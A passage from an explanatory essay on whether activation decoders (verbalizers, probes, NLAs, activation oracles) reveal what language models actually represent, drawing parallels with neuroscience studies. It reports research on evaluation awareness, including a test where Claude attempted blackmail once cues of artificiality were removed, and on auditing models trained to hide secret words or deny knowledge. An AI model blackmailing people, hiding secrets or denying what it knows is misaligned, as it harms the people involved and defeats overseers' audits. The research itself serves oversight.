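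To illustrate the possibility of error, suppose a model reads a passage in Galician, a language of north-western Spain that closely resembles Portuguese. Asked for the capital of the country where most speakers of the language live, it answers "Brasília" instead of "Madrid". A decoder that had output "Portuguese" from the activation would have correctly reported how the model represented the language, even though the passage was in Galician. The model's answer would be good evidence that the activation represented the language, but incorrectly.

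The same test would help show whether a model believes it is being evaluated. Unlike a belief, a state that merely reflects lettered answer options can't be wrong about whether the model is being evaluated. If a model mistook an ordinary request for an evaluation and behaved as it does in evaluations, that would be better evidence of a belief than any number of correct flags from a decoder.

### Decodable, but not in a form that predicts behaviour

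Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, measured how much the first two of these meanings can differ in the human brain. They used two sets of fMRI scans, each from 15 people looking at pictures of objects. One set covered the visual areas along the underside of the brain, and the other the whole brain. For each voxel, they trained a linear classifier on a small cluster of its neighbours to sort the pictures, for instance into animate and inanimate objects. This gave a map of where the category was decodable.

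They then made a second map using reaction times. A linear classifier draws a boundary between two categories, and the further a picture's activity lies from that boundary, the more clearly the picture falls into one category. If the brain sorts objects using the same information, people should sort pictures faster when their activity lies further from the boundary. For each distinction, 50 other people sorted the same pictures online as fast as they could, and the researchers looked for clusters where greater distance was associated with faster responses.

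The table shows the distinctions that they could decode from at least one voxel.

| Distinction | Voxels where it was decodable | Voxels where distance predicted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate (first set) | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate objects, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate (second set) | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate objects, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
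| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for everything else |

Animacy could be decoded throughout the visual pathway on the underside of the brain, including the earliest areas, but the link with reaction times was strongest in later areas. For faces and bodies, the number of voxels that predicted reaction times was about 2% of the number that could be used to decode the category.

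The zeros don't prove that the brain ignores the information in those places. With 15 people, a weak link could easily fail to reach significance, and the reaction times came from people who weren't scanned. Grootswagers and colleagues say that a positive result shows the information is in a suitable format for the decision, but does not imply a causal link with behaviour.

Ritchie and colleagues explain why predicting behaviour isn't enough. Suppose an office clerk copies every letter before passing it to the manager, and keeps the copies in a drawer. Anyone who reads the copies can predict the manager's replies, but the manager never opens the drawer. Similarly, a brain region can contain information that correlates closely with what the brain uses, but that no later stage reads. Ritchie and colleagues think methods like this one are the right direction, because these methods tie the detailed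 structure of the activity to a psychological model of how people decide. They don't think the results so far are enough to establish what a region represents.

### The same lesson from probes

Researchers who trained probes on language models had the same difficulties. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so one that accurately predicts a word's part of speech from a model's activations may have learned grammar from those examples. Researchers would conclude from the high accuracy that the model had learned grammar.

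In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 3. No language model can have learned these labels. If a probe can still predict them, it must be recognising the word and memorising its label. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the random labels, while a second scores 96% and 65%. The second is better evidence about the model, despite scoring slightly lower on parts of speech, because it was much less able to memorise labels.

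Control tasks test whether a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learned, but not whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which the model often didn't use it. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on. For example, the activations of a model that classifies film reviews as good or bad may reveal the tense of every verb, though the model doesn't need tense to classify the reviews. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how important the information is to the model's behaviour. Similarly, in the brain, motion can be decoded better from V1 than from V5/MT+.

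More recent work has mostly built this warning into its standard methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still lists the fact that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables among the field's unsolved problems. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers who find information in a model always link it to later states or to behaviour, usually by removing or changing that information.

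### Why verbalizers make the problem worse

Neuroscientists who accepted the dictum for linear classifiers would not have accepted it for more powerful ones. Ritchie and colleagues quote several who warned against non-linear decoders because a sufficiently powerful one could extract almost any feature, whether or not the brain could. The same concern applies to a verbalizer, which is a non-linear decoder with billions of parameters.

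Information theory shows how serious this is. Let h₁ be all of a model's activations at an early layer and h₂ all of its activations at a later layer, which the model computes from h₁. For any fact Y about the input,

I(Y; h₁) ≥ I(Y; h₂)

where I is the amount of information that the activations carry about Y. Processing can discard information or change its format, but it can't add any. So everything a model ever works out from its input is already present, in this sense, at the first layer. What the model's later layers add is a more usable format, and a powerful enough decoder doesn't need one.

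Suppose a model copies "34 × 12" from a list of exercises without working out the answer. Its activations carry information about both numbers and therefore about their product. A linear probe would have trouble finding the product, and the researcher could learn something from that failure about the format of the information. A verbalizer that can multiply might write that the model is thinking about 408. That number would be correct and decodable from the activation, even though the model never computed it. Similarly, a verbalizer that recovers the input text from the activation could notice that the text resembles a test and report that the model suspects one, even if the model had formed no such suspicion.

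Most verbalizers start as copies of the target model, so they can probably read formats similar to those the target's own layers can read. This makes a verbalizer in some ways a more realistic stand-in for the model's later stages than a linear classifier is for the brain's. But inferring that the target reads whatever its copy can read repeats step 4 of the dictum and has the same weakness. The copy has had extra training and a prompt that asks for the information, so its success doesn't show that the original reads that information while doing something else.

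### Representations that a model is ready to put into words

The best reply to these critiques is to start from what information a model uses, rather than from what can be decoded. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in July 2026, takes this approach. It draws on a theory of consciousness in which a small part of what the brain processes enters a shared "workspace", where it becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate control. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that play the same functional role in language models, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

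Their tool, the Jacobian lens, has no labels to learn from. It measures what an activation tends to make the model say. If researchers nudge one number in an activation at layer ℓ, the model's final layer changes slightly, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these sensitivities. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, token t), for t′ at or after t

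Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into word scores, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and that on average raising the first by 1 raises the score of "Spanish" by 3, while raising the second by 1 raises the score of "French" by 2. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the activation (2, 1) then scores 6 for "Spanish" and 2 for "French". The averaging matters because an activation can push the model towards a word in one context for incidental reasons. The averaged score reflects how much the activation generally disposes the model to say the word when the context calls for it.

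Each token therefore has its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for whatever can be built by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

#### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the J-space, the researchers measured how much of an activation lies along the directions of two words, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens's readout at the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden middle step like this, the swap produced the answer appropriate to the new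 concept 70% of the time.

The lens's definition guarantees some connection with the model's output, but not with its silent reasoning. The swaps would therefore be less impressive if they changed only the model's reports. The direction for "spider" might already include a bit of "8", in which case the swap would be changing the answer directly. But the best layers for swapping the hidden step were earlier than the best layers for swapping the answer, which suggests that the model used "spider" to work out "8".

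In another experiment, the researchers built a probe for each hidden step as usual, from average activations, and split its direction into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part made up only 10 to 15% of the probe's direction, measured by variance. Swapping along the inside part changed the model's answer in 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping along the much larger outside part changed it in 28%. When they also held the concept's J-space directions at their original values, so that later layers could not restore the concept there, the outside part's success rate fell to 6%. Most of what the ordinary probes detected therefore had little direct effect on this kind of reasoning.

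#### Readable everywhere, used only for some tasks

In the clearest case of a model not using information that a decoder can read, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage, set it different tasks, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
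| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Spot whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task was, and the pattern held across eight passages. A decoder would have been right to output "Spanish" every time, but the model relied on that representation only when it had to name the language or reason from it. When it continued the passage, it kept writing Spanish, so it must have had some other source of information about the language. Whether the model uses a representation therefore depends on the task, even for one word in one passage.

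A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to track how many characters it has written, and it breaks the lines in about the right places. Yet no number appears in the readout, and swapping the numbers changes nothing. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and after a swap that moved counts in the forties to the sixties, it answered 65.

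#### Does this meet the standard of use?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that language models use the decoded representations for reporting and for reasoning in several steps. When the researchers swapped a specific representation for another, the model's behaviour changed in the specific way that the supposed content predicts. This is much stronger evidence of use than decoding accuracy. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the swap an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the study.

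The swaps also come close to showing that the representations can be wrong. After the swap, the passage is in Spanish but Claude's internal state indicates French, and Claude answers as if the passage were French. However, the researchers introduced this error, so a mistake that the model made by itself, like the Galician one, would be more convincing.

The method often failed in a broader test, where the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that asked for different facts about them, such as a country's capital or its language. The model's top answer was correct for the new concept in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had been weak in the readout. Swaps of number words did especially badly, either because the model does small sums outside the J-space or because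 its working representation of a number doesn't line up with the direction for the word. The lens also covers only concepts whose name is a single token, and it lists words without showing how they relate, so a readout of "user", "lying" and "model" wouldn't show who is lying to whom.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the method on Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout while the model was still reading the prompt. The researchers removed the directions for these and about two dozen similar words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test then fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, which it had never done before the removal. Something to do with artificiality was therefore affecting the model's behaviour, and a decoded sentence alone could not have shown this. The exact cause is less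 clear, because the list mixed words for tests, such as "benchmark", with words for fiction. In most runs the model still refused, usually because it considered blackmail wrong.

None of this necessarily applies to the text that a verbalizer writes. A verbalizer receives the whole activation, and over 90% of the variation in it lies outside the J-space. A sentence about a suspected test could be based on the J-space, which the model reasons with, or on the rest. Training an NLA gives no special weight to the J-space, since the reconstructor's score depends only on how much of the variation it recovers. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, which is more than the J-space accounts for in the models that Gurnee and colleagues measured.

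## Does the text describe the system or only its input?

A verbalizer's sentence about a suspected test may come from text inversion rather than from anything the model uses in its reasoning. Text inversion is hard to notice because it can give the right answer to any question that can be answered from the prompt alone. Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem in a dispute about whether the brain predicts the next word.

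### Brain activity before a word begins

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine people with epilepsy while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that partly captures its meaning, and fitted encoding models to predict brain activity from the embeddings at different times before and after the word began. A word's embedding predicted activity better than chance up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, and the effect was stronger for words that were easy to guess. The researchers concluded that the brain constantly predicts the next word, as a language model does. Listeners could plausibly have been predicting words, since 50 people who read the transcript in a separate test guessed the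 next word correctly 28% of the time, compared with 6% for always guessing "the".

But suppose a listener's brain only registers the current word. In a Sherlock Holmes story, "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock". A regression that receives the embedding of "Holmes" can learn what the brain usually does during the word before it, and will then seem to have found "Holmes" in the brain half a second early. In the simplest linear case, the size of the illusion is a product of two correlations:

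(next word with current word) × (current word with brain response)

If the current word's embedding correlates at 0.3 with the next word's embedding and at 0.2 with the current brain response, the next word's embedding will correlate with that response at 0.06, even though the brain has predicted nothing. In a recording that covers 85,000 words, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.003, so 0.06 would look like a very solid finding.

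Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested this explanation by applying the same analysis to things that cannot predict the next word. They first reproduced both of Goldstein and colleagues' findings in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Then they replaced the brain data with the sound of the audiobook, measured as its overall loudness and its loudness in eight frequency bands. The embedding of the next word still predicted the sound before that word began, and predicted it better when the word was easy to guess.

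Goldstein and colleagues anticipated part of the problem by removing from each embedding the information it shared with the previous word's embedding, and their result survived. Schönmann and colleagues applied a more general version of this correction. The corrected embeddings could no longer predict one another, but they still predicted the earlier sound, including in the audio of the original podcast. The correction removes the overlap from the embeddings but not from the speech, and as long as an embedding identifies its word, a regression can learn what usually comes before that word.

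A second MEG dataset, from 27 people, used computer-generated speech. In this dataset, easy-to-guess words had no advantage in the sound and no reliable advantage in the brain recordings. The researchers would expect this if the effect comes from the stimulus, but the dataset also had far less data per person.

#### The case for prediction

One peer reviewer defended the original claim by asking whether picking up on the statistical structure of language isn't simply what prediction is. Schönmann and colleagues replied that a system can contain that structure without generating an expectation, as a spectrogram does. Another reviewer noted that the study doesn't establish that regularities in speech explain the whole effect. The researchers accept this, and say they were testing what counts as evidence of prediction, not whether the brain predicts. They think the brain probably does predict,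 because people read predictable words faster and their brains respond differently to surprising ones.

Goldstein and colleagues' best evidence that listeners predict upcoming words comes from cases where GPT-2 guessed the next word wrongly. Brain activity before the word matched GPT-2's guess, while activity afterwards matched the word people actually heard. But a brain that only registered the preceding words could produce the same pattern. GPT-2 computes its guess from those words, so the guess carries information about them, probably more than a surprising word does.

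*Reassessing prediction in the brain* reports a different test, comparing the code in brain activity before a word with the code after it. The two did not match, so the brain does not seem to activate the same representation early. A reviewer objected that the brain might hold predictions in a more abstract or compressed form, or as probabilities. The researchers replied that they had also added the next word's embedding to a model of the response to the current word, and this did not improve the model until people heard that next word. This is a good reply for any format that a linear model can capture, but the brain could still hold predictions in other formats.

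In *Language Models*, a commentary on Schönmann and colleagues' study, Antonello (2026) calls their explanation the "mirage" pathway and recommends causal experiments because encoding results are only correlations. Schönmann and colleagues suggest a more modest standard, counting brain activity before a word as evidence of prediction only where it gives a stronger result than the sound recording does. They also apply the argument to decoders and warn that more powerful ones may exploit subtler regularities.

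A verbalizer is among the most powerful decoders, and its counterpart to the sound recording is the prompt. If a competent reader who has only the prompt would write that the scenario looks staged, an auditor can't yet conclude anything about the model from a verbalizer's making the same remark, including whether the model suspects the scenario is staged.

### What an activation can add to its input

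A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so each activation h depends only on the weights W and the text x that the model has processed:

h = f(x, W)

The text includes whatever the model has written so far. Even when the model picks its next word partly at random, the word it picks becomes part of x. For any fact Y about the world, it follows that

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x, W)

An activation therefore can't hold more information about the world than the text and the weights combined. Someone with the prompt, the weights and enough computing power could recover everything a decoder might report, at least by running the model and decoding the activation.

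Privileged information therefore has to come from the input or the weights. Processing can add knowledge from the weights, so a prompt may mention only an athlete's name while the activation also indicates the sport. Processing can also make scattered clues easier to read. A missing article in one sentence and an odd preposition in another may each hint that an essay's writer grew up speaking Japanese, and the activation may combine those hints into one clear signal, though a patient expert could have found the same information in the essay. In practice, whether information counts as privileged depends on who is reading the text and on what the model will output when asked.

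### Giving a copy of the model the text instead

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared verbalizers with a demanding input-only baseline, a copy of the target model that received the original text and a question but no activations. The questions came from tests that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. For example, a text might mention a country, and the question might be what currency that country uses.

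They tested two methods. Patchscopes, from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, inserts a single activation into a copy of the target model that has had no further training. The other method uses a verbalizer, trained as in Pan and colleagues' work, that receives all of one layer's activations for the text. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the target, the verbalizer answered 64% of the questions correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. The baseline copy, which received only the text, also scored 64%. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, another small open model, the verbalizer scored 61%, Patchscopes 27% and the baseline 68%.

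They then tested whether activations contain enough of the input text for a verbalizer to answer from that text alone. They trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations, then gave the reconstruction and the question to a copy of the language model that had never received an activation. The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama.

| Fact asked for | Trained verbalizer | Copy given the original text | Copy given the reconstructed text |
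|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The last two columns are almost identical, so the reconstruction lost almost nothing that mattered for these questions. A single activation preserves less of the text, but answering from reconstructed text still worked well. When Li and colleagues allowed Patchscopes only one attempt per question, it never scored above 0.16. Answers from text reconstructed from the same single activation were clearly better on five of the six kinds of fact, and reached 0.44 on currencies.

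The verbalizer does lead on both questions about athletes, by seven or eight points. Part of that lead may come from the scoring, which counted an answer only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. The verbalizer had been trained to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chat model may not reach the answer within 20 tokens.

None of this proves that verbalizers work by inverting the text. It shows that they could, and that a good score on these tests can't tell anyone whether they did. Li and colleagues conclude that such tests can detect whether a model's processing has removed information about the input, but not whether the model has added knowledge of its own. The tie with the baseline is also less surprising than it may seem. The copy has the target's weights and the target's text, so it computes the same kind of activations on the way to its answer. A verbalizer can beat it only on questions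 where the model's activations contain something that the model doesn't give as an answer. (Li and colleagues also ran experiments with invented people, to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's.)

### Reconstructing the text on purpose

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) turned this indirect route into a method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. One model, the inverter, receives the activation at the last token of a short text and generates a reconstruction of the text, without access to the questions that will be asked about it. A separate model then answers those questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check the reconstruction to see whether the inverter lost the fact or the second model misread it. This check is impossible with a verbalizer that does both jobs at once.

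Training only on reconstruction gave mediocre results because it weights every word equally. So for each activation, Zhao and colleagues sampled eight reconstructions and scored them on whether they supported the right answers to a question about the gist and a question about a detail, and on how many of the original names and numbers they kept. They then trained the inverter to favor the high-scoring versions, and repeated this several times. With a small model from another family as the inverter, the average score for activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.39 to 0.62. On the same questions, an activation oracle scored 0.42 and a verbalizer trained by Pan and colleagues' method scored 0.48, although both had started as copies of the target model and the inverter had none of its weights.

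In a further test on one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, the older verbalizers invented a patient's name 87 to 99% of the time. The new method, with Llama itself as the inverter, did so 10% of the time. It rarely got the name right (3%, against 1 to 9% for the others), so it mostly left the name out, which is much better than inventing one. But it identified the patient's sex correctly only 70% of the time, the same as a model given no information about the patient, and its reconstructions became repetitive as training went on.

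"Faithful" in the paper's title means faithful to the source text. All of these scores measure how well the method recovers the input, and the training would penalise an inverter for correctly reporting that the target model had misread something. The method is therefore inherently limited as an account of what a model thinks. It could be more useful as a baseline. If a strong reader can infer everything a verbalizer has written from the reconstructed text, an auditor need not assume that the verbalizer extracted anything else.

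### Knowledge that the model doesn't report

The best evidence against a pure text-inversion account comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They looked for facts that would help a model predict the next word but that it has probably not learned to report when asked. They chose a blogger's age, the period a prose passage comes from (between 1700 and 1920), and the native language of a person writing an essay in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

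Qwen3-8B, the target model, then had to name the age group, the period or the language, given either the document or only an NLA's descriptions of activations from four to eight random points in the document. Bazzani and Mossing tried 32 wordings of each question, and Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the document for almost every wording.

The same model answered in both conditions, so the difference can't be due to one reader being more capable. The NLA had found privileged information by the usual definition, because Qwen's activations yielded something that Qwen did not report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the documents, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either source, so a better reader could find the clues in the text without the activations.

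The NLA may also have had advantages that the comparison doesn't control for. Its warm start trained it to make the kind of remarks Claude makes about a text, which may reveal a writer's background, while ordinary Qwen had no such training. Qwen also received eight descriptions of each activation, so the others could compensate for an error in one. A fairer comparison would use a copy of Qwen that had been trained on the same Claude descriptions but wrote its own from the text. If the NLA still did better, its advantage would come from the activations.

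Bazzani and Mossing's hint evaluation tests for information that the prompt doesn't contain. They showed Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. Sometimes Qwen chose the wrong option because of the hint, and sometimes it would have chosen it anyway. To find out which, the researchers ran the last question again without the hint, and they collected 438 cases of each kind. A judge then had to classify each case using the NLA's description of the activation at the final square. In an earlier test with similar prompts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had asked whether the squares marked right or wrong answers, which anyone could work out from the prompt.

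Performance on the hint evaluation improved early in the NLA's training and then plateaued, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the training recipe raised it much. One explanation they offer is that the activations contain little information about how the model would have answered a different prompt. This is plausible, because the model processes only the prompt it is given and doesn't obviously need to compute its answer to another.

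### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the same ability on thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. All four had also worked on activation oracles. They ran open models on prompts mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected responses and investigate them by editing the prompts.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function really returns numbers from 2 to 11. The misleading names caused this error, since it appeared only once in 30 attempts after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

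Each such experiment provides a known answer to the question of whether an edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The answer was "yes" if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved the rate by 15 or less. The "no" cases were hard to spot because each edit tested an explanation that the investigator had thought worth testing. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict the answers, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few features with short labels.

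None of the tools improved the predictions. With Gemma as the target, the researchers varied how many times Opus could consult a tool and how many tokens it could decode. Across these settings, the tools changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every change was within noise. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, and with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

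Opus did use the tools' output. In the randomNum case, the NLA's text described "generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus make the right prediction. In other cases the tools misled it, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but both were usually visible in the transcript already. Opus needed to know how the two were connected, and the NLA's text stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

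Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has better access to itself than an outsider does. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each model to predict the other's changes from the same data. In both cases, the outsider's predictions were as good as the model's own.

#### What this means for audits

Nobody knows the highest achievable score on this test, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The test also concerns fairly simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes. In a companion post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that auditors usually want to know what a model believed, for instance whether it knew that it was hiding its misconduct. A tool might detect such a belief without being able to predict the effect of an edit.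 But claims about beliefs often suggest that the belief affected the model's behaviour. If an auditor reports that a model considered a forbidden action legitimate, that is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it considered the action illegitimate. The researchers advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

They also acknowledge that most case studies in Anthropic's own system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a reader could conclude from the transcript. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the tool contributed.

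A common defence of NLAs is that they suggest hypotheses which auditors can then check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested four such successes reported by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the discovery that badly translated training data had made Claude answer an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two Claude models whose training data predated the paper, and asked for the five likeliest explanations. In every case, the correct explanation was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in all of them. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models a little. Still, an auditor could have got the NLA's suggestions in these cases by asking a language model.

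An auditor could apply the same comparison to evaluation awareness by having a strong reader comment on the same transcripts at the same tokens and counting how often the reader mentions a test. If the reader mentioned one on the same 26% of SWE-bench problems as the NLA, the NLA's text would add no evidence that Claude suspected a test. Claude might still have suspected one, since a model can notice what a reader notices.

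The three tools had all done well in earlier exercises, where researchers trained a model to have a secret and auditors tried to uncover it. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference lies in where the answer is. A taboo model's secret word, such as "moon", is in the target's weights and not in the prompt, so someone who has only the prompt can't look it up. The word may appear in the decoded text, where an auditor only has to notice that it doesn't fit. Gemma's mistake, by contrast, came from two names that were in the prompt.

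## Does the text report the target's knowledge or the decoder's?

Researchers train a secret word into the target, called a taboo model, but not into the verbalizer, so the verbalizer can name the word only by reading the target's activations or by guessing. But most facts are in both models' weights, which is why it was hard to tell whether Princess Diana's dates came from the activation or from the copy of the model that described it.

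Brain decoders have a milder version of this problem. The Texas decoder got its English from GPT-1, which had learned nothing from the participants' brains. If the decoder had output a mistake peculiar to one participant, such as the wrong birthplace for her grandmother, the mistake would almost certainly have come from her scan. A verbalizer usually starts as a copy of its target, with the same knowledge and mistakes. If the target has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so has the verbalizer, and finding that error in the decoded text doesn't show that it came from the activations.

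A verbalizer can also draw conclusions that the target hasn't, as the hypothetical verbalizer did when it multiplied 34 by 12. In its summary of activation oracles, Anthropic warns that an oracle might infer from scattered clues that a user is Irish, even if the target never combined those clues.

One remedy would be to use a verbalizer from a different family of models. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, but it did very badly. On questions about a country's currency, accuracy fell from 79% to 0%. They therefore kept a copy of the target as the verbalizer and gave the target knowledge that the copy lacked.

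### People who do not exist

Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. Other language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews about each person, and the researchers trained targets on these texts. There were three versions of the facts, with a separate target for each:

- In the first, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
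- In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the third, the names and the facts are all invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

In the test, the target processed only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizer, which had never been taught about these people, then received a phrase such as "The country of origin for", followed by the target's activations, and had to complete it. The test covered Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained by Pan and colleagues' method, with 8-billion-parameter Llama and Ministral models. The table shows how often the trained verbalizer was right with Llama.

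| Fact | Facts that fit the name | Shuffled facts, scored on what the target learned | Shuffled facts, scored on the original facts | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 72% | 3% | 94% | 0% |
| Food | 19% | 3% | 17% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Music | 33% | 6% | 49% | 0% |
| Sport | 29% | 8% | 36% | 0% |
| Board game | 42% | 1% | 42% | 0% |

An ordinary Llama model that received the sentence and no activations got 36% of the countries right, because names are good clues to nationality. This weakens the apparent partial success in the first column, where the verbalizer got every country right for Ministral.

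In the shuffled version, those clues conflict with what the target had learned. The verbalizer gave the country that suited the name 94% of the time and the country the target had learned 3% of the time. It even gave the stereotypical country more often for this target than for the one that had learned the stereotypical countries. Ministral's score fell from 100% to 1%.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled facts, scoring 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but it again had one attempt for each of the copy's layers. An ordinary Llama given the same number of attempts and no activations scored 19% on both.

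Both methods scored zero for every attribute of the invented facts. The target had learned these facts reasonably well and could itself complete 86% of the countries and 50% of the board games.

#### When only the verbalizer had learned the facts

Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement by teaching the verbalizer about an enlarged invented world, with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute, and having it read activations from an ordinary Llama that had learned none of this. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would score zero. The trained verbalizer scored 12% to 45%, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes scored 24% to 50%.

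Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since there were so few values to choose from, but the verbalizer supplied those guesses too. In a related test, both the target and the verbalizer had learned about the invented world, and the trained verbalizer averaged 24%, compared with 27% when the target had learned nothing about it. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different people, but it shows no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

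The zeros in the last column of the table are weaker evidence than they look. A verbalizer that has never seen the word "Zephyrball" would have to spell it out from an activation, which is much harder than choosing between cricket and skiing. The activation also may not contain the fact. A model can store someone's favourite sport in its weights without retrieving it every time it processes the person's name. Linear probes trained on activations from the enlarged invented world were right 18 to 38% of the time, which is better than guessing among ten possible values but suggests the information was only weakly present.

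The shuffled version avoids the vocabulary problem, because all its answers are real words. The reversed test avoids both problems, because the activations contain no facts about these people for the verbalizer to miss. It is therefore the best evidence that verbalizers present their own knowledge as the target's, but it doesn't show that they can't read knowledge an activation does contain.

### Facts that oracles did recover

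In the original paper on activation oracles, Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle only on activations from an unmodified model, then used it on copies that had later learned something new, so the oracle's weights couldn't contain the new information. Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled persona test with 100 people. For the open models, an untrained copy gave the right answer about 5% of the time and the full oracle about 14%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

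They also tested models with planted secrets. Across 20 taboo models based on Gemma-2-9B, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. The oracle also beat the earlier methods on models that had learned to treat the user as a man or as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender.

In another test, the researchers trained models to give bad advice on one topic, such as risky investments. They then asked each trained model and the original model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted the original's activations from the trained model's, and gave the oracle the difference. Because both models received the same prompt, the subtraction should have removed most of the prompt's content. An auditing agent that used the oracle's descriptions could usually work out roughly what topic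 the training had covered, though it was also allowed to question the models directly.

#### Do the two findings conflict?

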